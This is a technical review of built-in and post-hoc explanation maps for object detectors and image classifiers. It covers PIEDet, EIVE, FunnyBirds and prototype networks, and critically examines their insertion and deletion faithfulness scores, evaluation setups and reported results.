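The tests used 1,467 low-light photographs from ExDark, 433 hazy ones from RTTS and 2,308 with artificial haze from VOC2012-FOG. Xiang and colleagues explained only detections that had the right class, a confidence above 0.5 and an IoU above 0.5 with the annotated box. They tracked class confidence and IoU separately as they removed or added regions.

| Dataset | Method | Insertion, class | Deletion, class | Insertion, IoU | Deletion, IoU |
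|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExDark | PIEDet | 0.1621 | 0.3791 | 0.1628 | 0.2851 |
| ExDark | ODAM | 0.1912 | 0.3566 | 0.1910 | 0.2608 |
| RTTS | PIEDet | 0.1005 | 0.2793 | 0.1066 | 0.1618 |
| RTTS | ODAM | 0.0900 | 0.2709 | 0.1005 | 0.1523 |
| VOC2012-FOG | PIEDet | 0.3074 | 0.4059 | 0.2616 | 0.3995 |
| VOC2012-FOG | ODAM | 0.2995 | 0.3838 | 0.2680 | 0.3651 |

Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. ODAM has the better score in nine of the twelve pairs, including all six for deletion. PIEDet has the better insertion score in the other three pairs, two on RTTS and one on VOC2012-FOG.

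The other methods were Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, D-RISE and ScoreCAM, which weights feature maps by their effect on the class confidence. PIEDet scored better than both versions of Grad-CAM in all 12 comparisons, better than ScoreCAM in 11 and better than D-RISE in 10. These results don't suggest that built-in maps are worse than post-hoc maps in general. However, the comparison didn't include VX-CODE or Visual Precision Search, and search methods had the lowest deletion scores in earlier experiments on detectors.

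The gaps between PIEDet and ODAM are mostly small. ODAM's deletion scores are 3% to 9% lower, and the results come from a single training run without error bars. Six deletion results go in the same direction, but they amount to only about three independent comparisons, because the class and IoU scores on each dataset come from the same photographs and a detection that disappears affects both. Three independent comparisons would all agree by chance a quarter of the time.

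PIEDet's maps fit the annotations better than ODAM's, though their deletion scores are worse. On ExDark, 39.6% of the energy in PIEDet's maps fell inside the annotated boxes, compared with 35.6% for ODAM. The figures were 17.9% and 17.4% on RTTS, and 66.4% and 54.6% on VOC2012-FOG. PIEDet's training rewards high responses inside annotated boxes, so a better fit is expected whether or not the maps are faithful.

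### Scores without a baseline

For all six methods, the deletion area is larger than the insertion area in every result, which is odd. If both tests use the same fill and continue until they have changed the whole image, removing or adding regions in random order should give equal areas on average. This is because both tests would average the detector's output over random sets of visible regions, from none to all of them. A map with a larger deletion area than insertion area would therefore do worse than random order on at least one of the tests.

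It seems unlikely that all six methods are this bad. The tests may have stopped after changing only part of each image, which would keep the deletion area high and the insertion area low for any map. They may also have used different fills for insertion and deletion. Xiang and colleagues don't specify the fill or how much of the image the tests change. The fill matters especially on ExDark, because painting a dark region black removes little. A control that changes parts of the image in random order would show whether ODAM's 0.3566 is a good score, and whether its lead over PIEDet is large compared with both methods' lead over the control.

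The paper also has no randomisation test to show whether PIEDet's maps depend on what the prototypes learned.

### What PIEDet saves in time and memory

PIEDet was faster than ODAM and D-RISE, and it used less memory than ODAM. It took 1,314 seconds on ExDark against 2,044 for ODAM, 708 against 1,790 on RTTS, and 736 against 1,475 on VOC2012-FOG. D-RISE took between 4 and 13.5 hours. PIEDet needed about 1 GB of graphics memory or less, while ODAM needed about 9 GB because it calculates gradients, which requires storing the results of many layers.

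The reported times probably include more than making the maps. PIEDet processes 137 images per second, so it should take about 11 seconds to process the ExDark test photographs, and its maps then need only enlarging and averaging. If much of the reported time is overhead that all the methods share, PIEDet's speed advantage is larger than it appears.

### One map for several objects

PIEDet makes one map per class, so Xiang and colleagues adapted the test by using a single map for all the qualifying objects of a class in a photograph and averaging the results over those objects. ODAM normally makes a separate map for each detection, and the paper doesn't explain how its maps were used in this test.

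Using one shared map instead of a separate map for each person could change the scores. Suppose the photograph of two people is divided into the left person's head, torso and legs, the pavement, and the second person, and each person's detection starts with a confidence of 1. With separate maps, the deletion areas are 0.26 for the left person and 0.10 for the second, an average of 0.18. A shared map has to put one person first. If it ranks the second person first and then the left person's head, torso and legs, the left person's area rises to 0.46 and the second person's stays at 0.10, an average of 0.28. Ranking the second person later makes the average worse.

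If the test used ODAM's separate map for each object, some of ODAM's lead reflects its ability to explain one object at a time. This ability is useful to anyone who wants to know why the detector found the person on the left. If the test merged the maps into one per class, ODAM had the better deletion scores even without this advantage. Scores for photographs with only one object of each class would show whether ODAM still leads when this ability doesn't help it.

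### Which detector did the post-hoc methods explain?

Xiang and colleagues don't say whether they ran the post-hoc methods on PIEDet or on an ordinary YOLOv8. If they used YOLOv8, the table compares two detectors as well as two kinds of map. A detector that works better when parts of the image are missing would give any map better insertion scores and worse deletion scores. PIEDet's scores fit this pattern on RTTS but not on ExDark, where they are worse on both tests.

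The memory figures weakly suggest that all three methods ran on the same detector. D-RISE and ScoreCAM used the same amount of memory as PIEDet on each of the three datasets (999, 996 and 839 MB). PIEDet has 3% fewer weights than YOLOv8 and does 5% less computation, so memory use might have differed at least slightly if the methods had run on different networks. However, software often reserves memory in blocks, which could hide a small difference.

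If the post-hoc methods did run on PIEDet, the result is stronger evidence against the built-in map, because ODAM would then have predicted PIEDet's behaviour better than PIEDet's own explanation did. The two maps would also be less like competing explanations. The class score of a PIEDet detection is a prototype response at one grid position, so ODAM applied to that score explains the response by estimating which features it depended on.

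### Can a map score badly on deletion and still be faithful?

A built-in map can be correct and still get a poor deletion score. Suppose the detection of the left person comes from a grid position at the chest with a response of 0.9, and the features there depend mainly on the face. Covering the face lowers the response to 0.3, while covering the chest lowers it only to 0.8. A map that is brightest at the chest correctly shows where the detector computed the response, but the deletion test removes the chest first, and the response barely changes.

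This defence works only if the map is presented as showing where the responses were high and nothing more. A user who sees a bright chest will probably conclude that the detector recognised the person by the chest, and the deletion test shows that this conclusion is wrong. Xiang and colleagues present the maps as visual evidence for the detector's predictions and use deletion and insertion to measure faithfulness. By those measures, PIEDet's maps are somewhat less faithful than ODAM's on these datasets, though the size of the difference is uncertain because some details of the tests are missing.

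The poor scores may also come from PIEDet's averaging of maps from three scales, only one of which supplies a detection's class score. Scoring the map from that scale alone would test this. If its deletion score matched ODAM's, the averaging would explain the poor scores. If not, the more likely cause would be the wide receptive fields, and changing how the responses are displayed would not fix that.

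The deletion test has weaknesses, such as unnatural black patches and interchangeable cues, but these affect both sets of maps. They can't explain why PIEDet did worse unless they affect its maps more.

### EIVE: explanations from the decoder's attention

Three members of the PIEDet team used a different approach for detection transformers, the family of detectors that began with DETR. Xiang, Li and Dai (2026), in *EIVE*, build a map for each detection from the attention weights in the decoder, which determine how much each object query draws on each position of the feature map. The method works as follows:

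1. Choose the object to explain by giving its class and box. Find the query in the last decoder layer with the highest product of class probability and IoU with that box.
2. Collect that query's attention weights from all six decoder layers. For detectors with several scales, enlarge the maps to the size of the image and average them within each layer.
3. Weight each layer by the same product, calculated from the prediction the query would make at that layer.
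4. Compute two averages over the layers, an ordinary weighted average and a geometric one, which is low wherever any layer has a low value. The final map is the square root of their product, stretched to run from 0 to 1.

EIVE's detector uses the attention weights to produce its output, but it doesn't use the finished map, which EIVE calculates after the detection. Changing the map would therefore not change the output.

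The last step can also hide something the detector used. Suppose two layers are weighted equally, and one patch has a value of 0.4 in both. Its ordinary and geometric averages are both 0.4, so its final value before stretching is 0.4. Another patch has 0.79 in one layer and 0.01 in the other. Its ordinary average is also 0.4, but its geometric average is 0.09, so its final value before stretching is 0.19. The map shows the second patch less than half as brightly as the first, even though the decoder drew heavily on it in one layer, which may have determined the class or an edge of the box.

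Xiang and colleagues tested EIVE on five detectors with COCO photographs. Each table cell gives the insertion score, then the deletion score. VPS stands for Visual Precision Search.

| Detector | ODAM, class | VPS, class | EIVE, class | ODAM, IoU | VPS, IoU | EIVE, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.178 / 0.768 | 0.238 / 0.796 | 0.229 / 0.730 | 0.196 / 0.750 | 0.231 / 0.735 | 0.244 / 0.688 |
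| Conditional DETR | 0.170 / 0.290 | 0.206 / 0.298 | 0.224 / 0.297 | 0.073 / 0.116 | 0.078 / 0.112 | 0.088 / 0.115 |
| DAB-DETR | 0.045 / 0.174 | 0.061 / 0.174 | 0.055 / 0.180 | 0.021 / 0.081 | 0.019 / 0.080 | 0.027 / 0.081 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.273 / 0.332 | 0.310 / 0.314 | 0.387 / 0.321 | 0.287 / 0.181 | 0.255 / 0.153 | 0.477 / 0.162 |
| DINO | 0.278 / 0.325 | 0.281 / 0.317 | 0.318 / 0.322 | 0.378 / 0.179 | 0.287 / 0.159 | 0.446 / 0.156 |

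EIVE scored better than ODAM in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The tests also included D-RISE and two versions of Grad-CAM. Among all the methods tested, EIVE had the best insertion score in 8 of 10 cases but the best deletion score in only 3 of 10. It took 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per object, compared with about 0.2 seconds for ODAM and one to two minutes for Visual Precision Search.

The competing methods may not have been run with their best settings. Visual Precision Search divided each image into 50 regions rather than about 100, and D-RISE used 2,000 masks rather than 5,000. ODAM used features from the end of the backbone, before the encoder had processed them. Every method also used the annotated box and class as its target, rather than the detector's own output. This should matter little where the detector's box was accurate, but some of its boxes in the test may have had an IoU of only just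 over 0.5 with the annotated box.

The scores also vary greatly between detectors. EIVE's class deletion score was 0.730 on DETR and 0.180 on DAB-DETR, although their mAPs are similar (39.9% and 42.3%). All the methods had much higher deletion scores on DETR than on DAB-DETR, so the gap presumably comes from how the detectors respond to damaged images rather than from the explanation maps.

Xiang and colleagues applied EIVE to pretrained detectors that were not designed to be interpretable, so its success is not evidence for designing detectors that way. In that respect EIVE is a post-hoc method, though it reads quantities that the network computes anyway. Its results suggest that internal quantities can be a good source of explanations, at least on the insertion test.

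Combining the layers seems to add little to faithfulness. On DETR, the last decoder layer alone had a class insertion score of 0.224 and a deletion score of 0.740, compared with 0.229 and 0.730 for all six layers. The choice of average has a larger effect on how much of the map's energy falls inside the correct box. On Deformable DETR, that share was 74.5% with a plain average over the layers and 91.6% with EIVE's combination. This comparison includes no insertion or deletion scores, so it doesn't show that the more concentrated maps are more faithful.

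Xiang and colleagues also trained detectors to keep their attention near the annotated boxes. For Deformable DETR on images of a fixed size, this raised mAP from 38.2% to 39.6% and class insertion from 0.327 to 0.357. This training changes what the decoder uses, unlike a penalty on a finished heat map, so the maps could become tidier because the detector actually relies less on distant background. However, the results don't include deletion, a metric on which EIVE is weaker.

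### Birds with removable parts

Artificial images can allow better tests of image classifier explanations than photographs do. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset of artificial birds from which a beak or a tail can be removed without leaving a black patch. Its 50,500 images vary in viewpoint, lighting and background objects. They show 50 species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings.

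The training images include birds with missing parts, and the classifier learns to assign equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts. Removing a bird's beak in the test therefore doesn't produce an unusual image, so a drop in the score is more likely to reflect the missing evidence.

To measure correctness, Hesse and colleagues removed each part in turn and compared the drop in the class score with the importance that the explanation gave to the part:

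correctness = ½ + ½ × average rank correlation between importance and drop.

An explanation that ranks the parts perfectly scores 1, one that ranks them at random scores about 0.5, and one that reverses the order scores 0. Swapping only the two most important of the five parts gives a correlation of 0.9 and a score of 0.95. The tests also measured completeness and contrastivity. An explanation is complete if it includes all the parts that matter and leaves out those that don't. Explanations are contrastive if those for different classes highlight the parts that belong to each class.

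Among the 24 tested combinations of networks and explanation methods, built-in explanations ranked near both the top and the bottom. BagNet, which adds up the scores of small patches, had the best average over the three measures. A post-hoc method for vision transformers came second, ahead of the B-cos network, which scored better than other methods on the same backbone. ProtoPNet had poor correctness and contrastivity. So the choice of built-in explanation affects the result much more than whether the explanation is built in.

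BagNet probably does well because it processes different areas of the image more independently than other networks do, as Hesse and colleagues also suggest. Testing importance by removing one part at a time assumes that each part contributes separately, which is close to how BagNet works. A network that recognises a species from a particular beak together with a particular tail would be harder to explain with one number per part. All the methods were weak on correctness, and the assumption that parts contribute separately may be one reason.

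The comparison also required converting every explanation into importance scores for the five parts. For a heat map, this can mean adding up the values within each part. The conversion is less natural for ProtoPNet, whose explanation consists of matching patches, and Hesse and colleagues advise caution in comparing different types of explanation. They therefore also checked ProtoPNet's patches directly. Of 1,000 patches in test images, only 510 shared a bird part with the matching prototype's patch. Of the test patches, 26.3% touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% contained four or five of the five parts. These figures don't rely on the conversion, but they are still affected by the procedure that draws the patches, which often misplaces them.

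The post-hoc methods ranked differently on different backbones, and methods that work with any network did better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50. Rankings also change between detectors, so PIEDet's results on a single architecture may not hold for others.

### People and prototype explanations

HIVE, a 2022 study by Kim, Meister and colleagues, had people evaluate visual explanations from classifiers. Hesse and colleagues cite it for the finding that ProtoPNet's similarities often make little sense to people, and they regard their own count of mismatched patches as confirming this. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* cites HIVE and another study for the problem that confirmation bias makes it hard for users to guess a model's prediction correctly from its explanation.

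A user study like HIVE is evidence against the idea that prototypes are easy to understand just because they come from the model, but it can't show which kind of explanation is more faithful.

### How much prototype classifiers differ

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* compares three classifiers with built-in explanations, ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, on 22 measures and four datasets. All three used the same backbone, ResNet-50. The evaluation includes no post-hoc explanations of ordinary classifiers, so it can't show which approach is better. It does show how much the built-in explanations differ from one another. These are the results for the CUB photographs of birds:

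| Classifier | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Prototypes active per photograph | Negative weights per positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 | 0.25 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 | 0.54 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 | 0 |

A prototype counts as active if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity in the photograph. ProtoPNet has about 20 times as many active prototypes as PIP-Net, but this exaggerates the length of its explanations. In both classifiers, about 99.3% of the weights between prototypes and classes are zero, so the score for one species depends on about 14 prototypes on average. The evaluation examines only the five most active prototypes per photograph, because explanations normally show users just a few.

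Negative weights make the explanation harder to read because a close match with a prototype can lower a species' score. PIP-Net allows no negative weights, and it was still the most accurate of the three on all four datasets in this comparison. All three classifiers scored below their published accuracies because the training differed, and PIP-Net used a coarser feature grid than its designers had chosen.

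The evaluation also tested whether ProtoPNet's explanations could be cleaned up by removing prototypes that seemed to represent background. On CUB, this removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes and lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1%. The drop is weak evidence for the evaluation's conclusion that the removed prototypes had contributed significantly to the classification, because accuracy varied by more than a point between training runs and rose slightly on another dataset after the removal.

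To check the pictures, the evaluation added faint noise outside the highlighted region and measured how much the similarities and the maps changed. They should change little if the region contained everything that mattered. Although the pictures were all made with Prototypical Relevance Propagation, they were most reliable for PIP-Net and less so for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool. This is another reason to test a built-in explanation on the detector that will use it.
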